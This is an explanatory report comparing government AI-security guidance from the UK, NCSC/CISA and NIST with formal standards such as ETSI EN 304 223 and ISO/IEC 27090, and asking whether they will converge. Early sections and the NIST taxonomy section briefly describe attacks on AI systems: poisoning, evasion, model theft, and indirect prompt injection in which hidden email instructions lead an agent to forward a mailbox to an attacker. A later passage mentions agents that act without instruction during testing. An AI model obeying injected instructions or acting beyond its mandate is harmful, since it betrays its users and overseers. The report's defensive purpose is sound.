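# Whether government guidance on AI security will merge with formal standards

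## What formal standards and official guidance are, and how each is made

Organisations that want to protect an AI system from attack can use formal standards and official guidance. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish formal standards, which committees of experts and national delegations agree on by consensus. Government ministries and agencies issue official guidance on their own authority, in the form of advice, codes of practice, frameworks and catalogues of safeguards. Because they don't need anyone else's agreement, their guidance can appear within months, while a formal standard usually takes years.

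A security engineer looking for instructions at the end of 2026 finds the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote together. There is also a British government code of practice, a European Standard called EN 304 223, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 27090. The Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), gives the international standard's publication date as 14 October 2026. The engineer has to decide which of these to build to, which one a customer or auditor will accept as evidence, and whether the choice will still hold in three years. A wrong choice matters little if the documents are merging, but if they are not, a company may have to keep up with several texts that change on different schedules.

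### The attacks

All these documents deal with attacks on AI systems, a narrower subject than whether AI behaves safely. The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen types of attack, with about a page of advice on each, according to a summary of the same name by the consultancy IsecT (2026).

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. In evasion, the attacker crafts an input that the unmodified model will get wrong, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it. Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data, and model inversion means reconstructing some of that data. An attacker can steal a model by copying its files, or by querying it often enough to train an imitation. Prompt injection means giving a language model instructions that override those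 of its operator. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the system will read, such as an email or a web page.

IsecT stress that, besides these risks, an AI system still has the familiar security problems of the conventional computers and networks it runs on.

### The bodies that write the documents

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2021) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use.

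The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (2026) define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership alone decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has only the right to be heard and to appeal, not a veto.

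ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), work through national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) in the UK. They share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, which has one subcommittee for security, SC 27, and another for artificial intelligence in general, SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) traces SC 27 back to a working party of the early 1980s with five member countries. One of SC 27's current working groups, on security controls and services, wrote ISO/IEC 27090.

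EU Regulation 1025/2012 recognises three European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications, produced EN 304 223.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, publishes the most official guidance. NIST has "standards" in its name and calls some of its publications standards, notably in cryptography, but they belong with official guidance because it issues them itself, without a vote of national delegations. The rest of the guidance comes from national cyber agencies, such as the NCSC and CISA, and ministries, such as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

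### From proposal to international standard

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have used a single set of procedures, which ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its committees that May. A committee may first explore an idea for up to 24 months in a preliminary stage. The steps after that are as follows.

1. Proposal. A national body, or one of a few other eligible parties, submits a draft or at least an outline. The committee's participating members, the countries that take an active part and vote, have 12 weeks to decide, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. Four or five countries, depending on the size of the committee, must also commit experts to the work.
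2. Preparation. Those experts write a working draft. This stage has no set length and lasts until they reach consensus.
3. Committee draft. The members comment for eight weeks, or for up to 16 if the chair allows it, and the committee must respond to every comment. It may go through several drafts. The chair can skip this stage where the experts already agree.
4. Enquiry. The draft goes to every national body for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.
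5. Approval. If the committee makes technical changes after a successful enquiry, it normally puts a final draft to a six-week vote with the same thresholds. Nobody can make further technical changes at this point. A draft that needed none after the enquiry skips this vote.
6. Publication, within six weeks.

At their default lengths, the four rounds of voting and comment take 38 weeks. They take only 20 if a project shortens the first ballot, skips the committee draft and needs no technical changes after enquiry. The rules also allow the committee and the central offices up to 50 weeks in total to prepare, circulate and publish the text after the committee stage, the enquiry and the final vote. Any further time goes to drafting and argument, which can take years on a contested subject.

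Under ISO/IEC rules, the central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage 36 months after entering the work programme, unless the committee has obtained the single permitted extension of up to 12 months. For comparison, work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022.

The committee chooses a stability date, until which users can expect the published text to stay the same. The date already appears in the drafts sent out for the enquiry and final votes, and for a first edition it can be at most five years away. The committee may revise the standard sooner, but a revision is a new project and goes through most of the same stages. The committee cannot use the quick correction procedure to replace outdated information.

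### Shorter routes

Committees can publish sooner in several ways, but the resulting document has weaker agreement behind it or a lesser status. One is the technical specification (TS), for a subject that is still developing or on which a full standard has not won enough support. A TS needs one eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority. Another is the publicly available specification (PAS), which answers an urgent market need and requires only a simple majority. A PAS may be written by a working group or adopted from an existing document by an outside organisation. After six years at most, the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse.

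Neither of these is a full international standard. Organisations used to have two ways to turn an outside document into one. The fast track took an existing text straight to the enquiry vote, and PAS transposition was a similar route in JTC 1 for specifications from industry consortia. ISO explains that a single Adoption Process has now replaced both. A participating country, the committee's secretariat or certain partner organisations may propose a document from any source, provided its owner consents. That wording does not exclude a government agency's text. The committee holds a four-week ballot on whether to start, again with a two-thirds threshold, and the document then goes to the normal 12-week enquiry.

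The process is fast because the committee does not redraft the text. If comments at the enquiry show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends unless the document's owner agreed in advance to move it to the ordinary process. An agency that uses the fast process therefore has to offer a text that other countries can accept almost as written.

ETSI has a faster process for technical specifications than for European Standards (ENs). According to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, a technical specification suits cases where speed matters, and the committee that drafted it also approves it. An EN needs the agreement of countries. National standards organisations hold a public enquiry and cast weighted votes within the same 90 days, and ETSI's *Standards making process* puts the threshold at 71% of the weighted votes cast. If the committee then changes the text in response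 to technical comments, the countries vote again over a standard period of 60 days.

An EN also creates duties that a technical specification does not. ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023) requires national organisations to adopt each new EN as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. While an EN is being developed, they must refrain from national projects that could prejudice it, an obligation known as standstill. When the European Commission has requested the standard in support of EU law, only the national bodies of the European Economic Area vote, which excludes the UK.

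### How a government body issues guidance

NIST usually publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, revises the text and issues it. The comment period varies with the document. Of two drafts released in September 2025, one was open for comment until 20 October and the other until 5 December. For larger projects NIST also holds meetings. In 2013 a presidential order gave it 240 days to draft a cybersecurity framework. Nextgov's *NIST cyber framework depends on you* (2013) reported that NIST combined public workshops with feedback through a website and planned a comment period for the end.

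Public comment on a NIST draft can resemble the enquiry stage of a formal standard, but commenters have no vote, and NIST can publish over their objections. NIST can also reopen a document on its own initiative. In September 2013, after outsiders raised concerns about the security of an algorithm in one of its cryptographic publications, NIST put that publication out for a new round of public review. Two months later it announced a review of its whole process for developing cryptographic standards. That review led to Regenscheid's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, which sets out NIST's principles and procedures and went through two rounds of public comment.

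Cyber agencies use a less formal process. Their staff draft the guidance, often with counterparts abroad, and the agencies' leaders approve it. The agencies then publish it online, commonly without releasing a draft for the public first. Guidance gains support through endorsements. For instance, cyber agencies around the world endorsed the NCSC and CISA guidelines, which gave the guidelines international standing without a ballot.

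### "Shall", "should" and certification

In ISO/IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement, which a user must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. Requirements must be objectively verifiable, so a committee may not require something to be "sufficiently strong".

An independent body certifies an organisation or product if an audit shows that it meets a standard's requirements. Recommendations give an auditor nothing definite to check. ISO/IEC 27090 is a formal standard, but it gives guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating attacks, so it is a poor basis for certification. EN 304 223 is meant to set testable requirements. The division between formal standards and official guidance is therefore not the same as the division between binding and advisory language.

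Even a requirement worded with "shall" binds only those who choose to claim conformity, or whom a law or contract obliges to follow the document. However, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warned that after an accident or a dispute a judge might expect a company to have known and followed the non-binding parts of a standard too.

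### Four things "convergence" can mean

People who predict that guidance and standards will converge may mean different outcomes. The weakest is shared vocabulary and content, where the documents list the same attacks and specify the same controls (safeguards such as checks on where training data came from). This can happen without any institution deciding on it, simply because their writers read the same research.

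Adoption goes further because one body takes over the other's text. Hall describes an example in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a DSIT post. The British code of practice drew on the NCSC and CISA guidelines. ETSI then published a technical specification, TS 104 223, which became the basis of EN 304 223. A government can also copy a formal standard into its own document.

Recognition keeps the texts separate, but a law or a contract gives one of them weight. A ministry may accept a supplier's conformity with a standard as proof that the supplier has followed the ministry's code. In the EU, the Commission can request a standard and then cite it in the Official Journal. Anyone who follows the cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

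There is a single text only if one of the two documents is withdrawn. Standards bodies routinely withdraw their own conflicting documents. CEN's rules require a technical specification or national standard to be withdrawn once a European Standard conflicts with it. A government code is neither, so these rules do not apply to it. The British government could keep its code online alongside EN 304 223, revise it next year, and let the two diverge.

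## The view that official guidance is the first draft of a standard

In its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the UK government promised to update the code to mirror whatever text ETSI agrees. The government treats the code as a draft that ETSI turns into a standard. Other countries adopt the standard, and Britain then brings its own wording into line. If most governments worked this way, guidance and standards would converge as governments adopted the agreed text.

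Supporters of this view expect a ready text to save a committee much of its drafting time. DSIT chose ETSI partly for its speed. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) also mentions that industry has a key role at ETSI and that ETSI's standards are free.

Agencies are also supposed to contribute knowledge of attacks. The NCSC responds to significant cyber incidents in Britain and tracks how the threat changes. Hall argues that if the work on standards draws on practical guidance and "real threat intelligence", the tools for managing AI cyber risk can keep pace with the technology's growth.

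The rest of the argument is that a European Standard reaches further than a British code, because national standards bodies across Europe must adopt the standard, while no foreign body has to act on the code. The NCSC's slide presentation *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* gives international alignment on minimum requirements as a reason for wanting a standard. Officials already knew the process because they had taken a code on consumer devices through ETSI.

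### From the guidelines to the code

The text goes back to November 2023, when the NCSC and CISA published their guidelines and 19 international partners endorsed them. The guidelines were only one of many influences. The code lists related publications beside most of its 13 principles, and the guidelines appear beside seven.

From 15 May to 9 August 2024, DSIT held a public call for views on a draft code with 12 principles. It also asked whether respondents agreed with using the code to create a global standard at ETSI, so they knew their comments could shape both the code and the standard. DSIT received 123 responses. Of the 116 that answered the question about the standard, 80% agreed, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory straight away. Some supporters urged DSIT to engage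 with similar work in the US and the EU.

Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each principle, but only 45% thought the draft gave organisations enough detail. Half wanted more principles or provisions.

The government then rewrote much of the text. It added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life. It renamed "data controllers" as "data custodians", because the old term already has a meaning in data protection law. Some obligations became stricter. The draft only recommended using cryptographic hashes, which let a recipient check that a file is authentic, but the final code requires developers to release them for the model components they share. Other obligations became looser. The draft required operators to ensure that they could restore a system to a known good state, and the final code only recommends it.

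DSIT decided against more detailed provisions because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. It also cut back several provisions on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some respondents had found them too detailed, given that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. Much of the detail went into the UK government's separate *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written by John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology firm Kainos. The guide also refers to foreign guidance, including Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems.

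DSIT published the code on 31 January 2025. It was already written like a standard, with a scope, a glossary, and "shall" and "should" used as standards bodies define them.

### From the code to a European Standard

ETSI's committee on securing AI took over the code and the guide. According to ETSI (2025), the committee includes cybersecurity experts and representatives of international organisations and government bodies. In April 2025, less than three months after the code came out, ETSI published the specification TS 104 223. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, described the specification as based on the British consultation. The guide became a technical report, TR 104 128, which gives advice and examples for carrying out the provisions.

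ETSI developed EN 304 223 on its members' initiative, not at the Commission's request. Any four members can propose a European Standard. ETSI sent a draft to the national standards organisations on 8 September 2025 for a combined enquiry and vote. Voting closed on 8 December, and ETSI adopted the standard that day. National organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. It took effect as a national standard in Estonia on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its version a week later.

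The standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has 72 provisions under the code's 13 principles. The principles follow the life of a system through design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Most name the groups primarily responsible: developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who deploy it; and data custodians, who control the data it needs.

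Many provisions apply ordinary security practice to AI. For example, organisations must keep an inventory of their assets, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and test their plans for handling incidents. Others exist because of how AI systems work. Developers who train a model on public data must record where they got it, so they can later check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them.

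A separate specification, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system meets these provisions. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) also announced an upcoming report, TR 104 159, that would apply the principles to generative AI and be more prescriptive where necessary.

### What ETSI changed

ETSI changed very little of the code. The code and the EN have the same 72 provisions in the same order. Apart from spelling, numbering and footnotes, the wording differs in five of them, and ETSI did not change any "shall" to "should" or any "should" to "shall". The table compares some of these provisions and the other passages that ETSI changed.

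| Passage | Code (January 2025) | TS 104 223 (April 2025) | EN 304 223 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an external provider | Check that the provider follows "this Code of Practice" | Check that it follows "the present document" | Same as the TS |
| Protection of sensitive data | Required | Required, with a cross-reference to another clause | Same as the TS |
| Log of changes to prompts | Developers "may" share it | Developers "can" share it | Same as the TS |
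| Testing before deployment | Organisations "should also consider" it | A note on considering it | Same as the TS |
| System operators | Those who embed or deploy AI | Also those responsible for "ongoing maintenance" | Same as the TS |
| End-users | Employees and "UK consumers" | Employees and "consumers" | Same as the TS |
| Publications cited | Listed beside the principles | 21 works, all "necessary" for applying the document | The same 21 works, none required for conformance |

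The changed definitions affect the scope. A contractor who only maintains an AI system someone else installed is a system operator under the specification, but arguably not under the code. ETSI (2025) also added notes connecting the groups to the EU's AI Act. For instance, developers can be "providers" under the Act when they place a system on the market.

The change to the references matters most to auditors. ETSI's specification listed 21 works as normative, meaning that a user needs them to apply the document. They included a quick guide from Google, a white paper from Amazon and the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Taken literally, this requirement meant that a company could not apply the specification without consulting its competitors' policies. The EN lists the same works as background reading.

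ETSI's draft of September 2025 already had this correction, so it did not come from the national vote. The vote does not seem to have changed any requirement. Technical comments would have led ETSI to hold a committee meeting and a second vote, but ETSI adopted the EN on the day the first vote closed, and the standard's history lists only one round. In Lithuania, the public enquiry on the draft had attracted no comments by 9 November, about two weeks before it ended. British organisations could comment at an online session on 6 November.

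Several errors also carried over into the EN. Its definition of end-users refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" places on other groups, but the standard never identifies this code or lists it among its references. The provision on sensitive data cites a clause on supply chains for details on securing data, and the next provision cites the clause on infrastructure for rules on open-source software. The committee seems to have swapped the two cross-references when it wrote the specification, and nobody corrected them in the EN.

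In its response to the consultation, the government announced that it had raised a provision on continuous monitoring from "should" to "shall", but the code it published the same day uses "should". Either officials changed their minds at the last moment or someone forgot to make the edit, in which case the obligation is weaker than the government intended. ETSI kept "should" in both the specification and the EN.

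### The promised update to the code

The government has been slower to update its own text. On the page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), it repeats its promise to update the code and the guide to mirror ETSI's versions. On 19 May 2026, more than a year after the specification and five months after the EN, the page still showed no update since 31 January 2025.

So far this makes little practical difference, because an organisation that follows either text does nearly everything in the other. The similarity may also explain the delay, since officials would gain little from reissuing the code to change a few definitions. The gap will widen if ETSI revises the standard and the government does nothing, or if a new kind of attack leads the government to revise the code first. By May 2026, Britain had shown that a government's text can become a standard, but not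 that the government will then give up its separate version.

### Speed, threat knowledge and reach

ETSI turned the published code into a European Standard in just over ten months, while ISO and IEC took four years over ISO/IEC 27090. But the ten months exclude most of the drafting and consulting, which DSIT and the NCSC did before ETSI's part began. The European Standard took 25 months counting from the guidelines of November 2023. That is still much faster, although the two standards are different kinds of document.

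The evidence that agencies contributed special knowledge of threats is weaker. The EN cites the AI Exchange of OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, beside ten principles, more than any other publication. It cites the guidelines beside seven. Anyone on a standards committee could have read the AI Exchange. The NCSC may have contributed less visibly, for instance by deciding which risks deserved a requirement. DSIT held workshops with it to make sure that the code covered the risks respondents had raised. But the provisions are general, and it is hard to find one that an agency would have needed intelligence reports to write.

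The claim about reach holds well in Europe, where even national standards organisations that took no part in the British consultation had to adopt the text. Outside Europe, the EN creates no such duty. A company in Japan or Brazil is as free to ignore the EN as it was to ignore the code, although the government calls its aim a "global standard" and ETSI has members in more than 60 countries.

### Whether ETSI built consensus or endorsed a British text

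Sceptics can cite the speed of the process as evidence that ETSI gave a British policy document a European label. Consensus should mean that people with different interests have argued over a text and changed it until they could all accept it. Here, one government wrote the requirements, ran the consultation and decided which comments to accept. ETSI's committee then altered five provisions, none of them in substance, and the national organisations apparently altered nothing.

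Those who hold this view can reply that much of the arguing took place earlier. The NCSC's partners had endorsed the guidelines, and respondents to the call for views had obtained a new principle, new definitions and many wording changes. A committee that receives a text after such a process may have little left to dispute. Consensus also does not require redrafting a text if no important party sustains an objection to it, and each national organisation had 90 days to object or vote against the standard. ETSI's announcement, reprinted in SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, emphasises that the standard was "extensively reviewed" as well as formally approved.

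The reply is convincing on procedure but weaker on whether the earlier consultation can substitute for a European one. Of the 72 organisations that told DSIT where they had their headquarters, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and only 7% (about five) in the rest of Europe. Some trade bodies also represented members in other countries, so European input was somewhat larger than this. Even so, the countries that now have to adopt the standard had little part in shaping it while its content was still open. The uncorrected cross-references also weaken the claim of extensive review.

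The wording of the provisions probably made agreement easier too. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could be confidential. A bank and a start-up can both accept that sentence while disagreeing about what it requires. Hall describes the EN's requirements as clear and testable, but an auditor needs something more specific to test compliance with a provision like this one. That detail belongs in TS 104 216 and TR 104 128, and ETSI's committee can approve both types of document without a vote by the national organisations.

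## The view that guidance should remain a separate and faster track

In the United States, official guidance on AI security has mostly stayed with the agencies that wrote it. On 9 November 2026, less than four weeks after ISO and IEC published their standard on attacks against AI systems, NIST released a new draft of its own document on the subject. People who want guidance to stay separate consider this division of labour sensible, because committees can agree on requirements that hold for years while agencies advise defenders on newer attacks.

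### The case for two tracks

Supporters argue first that formal standards change too slowly. Attackers change their methods as soon as a defence works, but users of an ISO/IEC standard can expect its text to stay the same for up to five years. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. If defences need constant updating, documents that list them presumably do too.

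The proof counts only against standards that prescribe particular defences. A committee can require organisations to monitor and update their systems without ever having to revise that requirement, and EN 304 223 already recommends continuous monitoring.

Another argument for keeping guidance separate is that cyber agencies learn about attacks from victims and intelligence work, and cannot show all of this to a committee that includes companies and foreign delegations. They can publish advice that leaves out the source, but any committee can then use that advice. Secrecy is therefore a reason for agencies to write first, but not to keep guidance and standards separate. NIST's main document on attacks also does not seem to depend on secrets. When NIST (2026) announced the latest draft, it said the draft was based on a literature review, conversations with experts and research by its own experts.

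Guidance is also free, whereas ISO and IEC sell their standards. But ETSI's standards are free too, so a government that wants its text to stay free could take it to ETSI.

Finally, no participant can block guidance, whereas a large enough minority of countries can vote down an ISO/IEC standard. An agency can publish advice that makes a company's product look bad even if the company objects. When several agencies write guidance together, one that dislikes the text can leave its name off.

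An agency's own government can still interfere with its guidance. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Within weeks NIST had renamed projects and was using the new term in its drafts. ISO, IEC and ETSI still write "AI", so the vocabulary of American guidance has moved slightly further from that of formal standards for a reason unrelated to attacks.

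### How NIST's documents fit together

NIST splits its AI security guidance among several documents. Its taxonomy names and classifies the attacks. The overlays, once NIST finishes them, will set out which controls an organisation should use, and a separate profile will help it decide what to do first. A newer programme deals with agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending messages or running code.

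The taxonomy is the oldest of these and the only one with a finished text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, AI 100-2. Hamin and four co-authors (2026) have drafted its successor, SP 2400-102, under the same title. One co-author works for the UK's AI Security Institute and another for the company ElevenLabs, so NIST can bring in outsiders without convening a standards committee. The draft sorts attacks by the kind of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It concentrates on attacks against agents, which it also indexes separately. These can do more damage than the same attack on a chatbot. Instructions hidden in an email might make a chatbot write a misleading summary, but an agent with access to the mailbox could forward its contents to the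 attacker.

The overlays build on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a selection from the catalogue, adjusted to a particular use. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project will cover five uses:

- adapting and using a generative assistant, such as a large language model
- using and fine-tuning a predictive system
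- running a single agent
- running several agents together
- developing AI systems

NIST plans to draw on both the taxonomy and the catalogue, so an organisation should be able to find the controls against a given attack.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, such as sharing public updates during recovery from an incident. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), goes through these outcomes and proposes priorities for organisations that are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, or facing attackers who use AI. For some outcomes, including public updates, it adds only that standard cybersecurity practices apply to AI systems.

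The draft's sources show that this work has depended little on formal standards so far. Its 52 references include academic papers, other NIST publications, guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency and a security framework from the company Databricks, but no ISO or IEC standard. Megas and colleagues do ask readers which guidelines and standards to add.

NIST launched its programme on AI agents in February 2026. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026) promises voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization", support for open protocols and research on how agents can prove their identity. The first steps were a request for information on securing agents, a paper on agent identity and a series of listening sessions, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The identity project may lead to a demonstration of how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents,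 in which case NIST would be drawing on standards as well as contributing to them.

| Work | First public text | Latest text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy (AI 100-2, to become SP 2400-102) | Draft, October 2019 | Draft of the third edition, 9 November 2026 | Open for comment until 18 December 2026; the 2025 edition is the latest final one |
| Control overlays (formerly COSAiS, now COSIS) | Concept paper, August 2025 | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 | No public draft listed as of 20 October 2026 |
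| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596, now the Cyber SI Profile) | Concept paper, February 2025 | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | NIST reviewing comments in November 2026 |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Announcement, February 2026 | Post on managing agents' identities, 27 October 2026 | Under way |

The October post, by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, is the second in a series on agent identity.

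### How fast NIST has been

NIST's record only partly supports the argument from speed. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns et al., 2019) was the first draft of NIST's taxonomy, but NIST never finalised it. In March 2023 NIST issued a replacement, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), and took comments on it until the end of September. The final text came out in January 2024, more than four years after the first draft. ISO and IEC took about as long to produce ISO/IEC 27090.

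Revisions of the taxonomy have been quicker. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) dates the second edition to 24 March 2025, less than 15 months after the first, and the draft of the third followed in under 20 months. Because new attacks keep appearing, the pace of revision matters more than the slow start. A company using the taxonomy in 2026 had an edition from the previous year and a free draft of the next.

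The overlays and the profile are late. NIST had hoped to release the first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline instead, and the fiscal year ended without a public draft. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reported that a full public draft of the profile would follow the preliminary one later in 2026. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists three more working sessions in April and May, but no new draft.

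Meanwhile, ETSI adopted EN 304 223 less than four months after NIST published the concept paper for its overlays. The comparison favors ETSI because it started with a finished British text and because the overlays should be more detailed than the EN. But NIST also had an existing text to build on, SP 800-53.

NIST probably takes this long because it consults so much. For the profile alone, it held two workshops, six working sessions and a comment period. It consults people because it wants them to use the result, but this takes up much of the time it saves by not holding votes. It can still publish unfinished work, and Megas and colleagues note that federal agencies may use the ideas in the draft before NIST completes the related publications.

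### The cyber agencies' joint guides

National cyber agencies consult less and choose narrower subjects. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published advice on deploying AI systems developed by others. Most of them also published a guide on AI data in May 2025. It covers the data supply chain, data altered by attackers, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. The agencies recommend recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes.

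In December 2025, CISA and its Australian counterpart led the writing of a guide on AI in industrial control, for the operators of plants such as power stations and waterworks. German and Dutch agencies also took part. The advice is to understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) followed in October 2026, with ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents, during training or testing, do things nobody told them to do. The guide concerns controlling agents more than defending against attacks, but it shows how the agencies build on one another's work. It ties the practices to outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and draws on NIST's guide to handling incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal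 agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described the agencies' October guidance as the federal government's most detailed on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models.

These guides are the best argument for a separate track. An operator deciding whether to connect a language model to a water pump wants advice that fits the plant, and might wait years for a committee to take up the question. The agencies' speed is hard to measure, since they rarely say when they began drafting. They also choose when to revise, and may not do so promptly. The British government left its code unchanged for more than a year after ETSI altered the text.

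Separate guides can still end up in a standard without anyone having to plan for it when they are written. The 2023 guidelines from the NCSC and CISA were also joint guidance, and DSIT used them in writing the code that became EN 304 223.

### The legal preference for consensus standards

US law appears to favour the opposite arrangement. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may do otherwise if such a standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but its head must explain the decision to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. In Circular A-119, revised in 2016, OMB tells agencies to prefer these standards to ones the government writes for itself. It also encourages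 agency staff to join standards committees on an equal footing with other members.

Read strictly, this means an agency can write its own guidance temporarily, while no suitable standard exists, but should switch to one when it appears. For AI security, suitable standards may have appeared with EN 304 223 in December 2025 and ISO/IEC 27090 in October 2026.

In practice the Act leaves NIST a lot of room to issue its own guidance, because it regulates which standards agencies use and does not forbid them to publish advice. NIST is also required by statute to develop security standards and guidelines for federal information systems other than national security systems. The Act makes an exception for impractical standards, so a department that already organises its security around SP 800-53 could argue that adopting a differently arranged ISO text would mean doing the work twice. A reliable published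 crosswalk, a table that matches the controls in SP 800-53 to those in the ISO text, would weaken that argument.

NIST's own description of its work is harder to reconcile with a separate track because, at least on paper, NIST expects standards committees to use what it writes. Hamin et al. intend their draft taxonomy "to inform other standards" and future practice guides by providing a common language. NIST says that the draft's two indexes of attacks allow "fine-grain referencing", so a committee writing a standard could cite a particular attack without redefining it. NIST has also promised guidelines for "industry-led standardization" of agents.

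### Zero drafts

NIST has gone further in another project, writing first drafts for standards bodies. According to the project's page, people kept raising two needs that are hard to meet together: producing AI standards quickly, and getting contributions from many people who don't normally sit on standards committees. In response, NIST announced in March 2025 that it would gather those contributions itself and turn them into a "zero draft", a text complete enough for a committee to start from.

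For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, releases a draft and revises it. It then submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, expects further rounds of input before NIST submits a final version (*NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation*, 2026).

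Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST will give the text to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI in general. If INCITS/AI proposes a project and SC 42 accepts it, the project goes through the usual stages. To make this easier, Amironesei and Dunietz already use "shall" and "should" in the ISO/IEC sense and take several definitions from an existing ISO/IEC standard.

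NIST also plans to give up control of the text. Its outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), says the agency will have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor. Amironesei and Dunietz say that NIST expects to contribute heavily but will be "just one voice among many", and that it does not expect to maintain its own version. If the American plan works, only the standard will remain in use, whereas Britain promised to keep its code and update it to match ETSI's text.

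The project has not produced a standard yet. It may not save much time overall, because the drafting still has to be done, though it happens earlier and involves more people. NIST took 16 months to get from the announcement to the first full draft, and SC 42 has not yet received a proposal.

The two pilot topics are the documentation of datasets and models, and testing and evaluation. NIST has listed AI system designs and synthetic content for a possible extension. None of these topics is security, which could mean that NIST prefers to keep control of its security documents. A more mundane explanation is that it adjusted the pilot topics to avoid overlap with existing standards projects, such as ISO/IEC 27090, which was already under way in 2025.

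### A separate track that also feeds standards

The best test of whether NIST is running a separate track is whether it keeps revising a text after a standards body has taken up the subject. NIST intends to stop revising its zero drafts at that point, but it has kept revising its AI security guidance and plans more documents of its own. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants about incidents that include attacks on AI systems. The follow-up work it lists includes an update to NIST's own guide on handling incidents, but no proposal to a standards body.

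NIST contributes mainly vocabulary to formal standards and keeps the choice of controls for itself. The structure of the overlays is better evidence of this than the timing of the November draft, which proves little because work on the draft must have started well before ISO/IEC 27090 came out. Each overlay will select controls from SP 800-53, which NIST maintains and federal agencies already use. A company outside the United States would also have to work from that catalogue to apply an overlay, and an international committee would have to rewrite an overlay before adopting it. The taxonomy would be much easier to hand over, perhaps through ISO's Adoption Process, because a list of attacks and definitions makes sense in any country.

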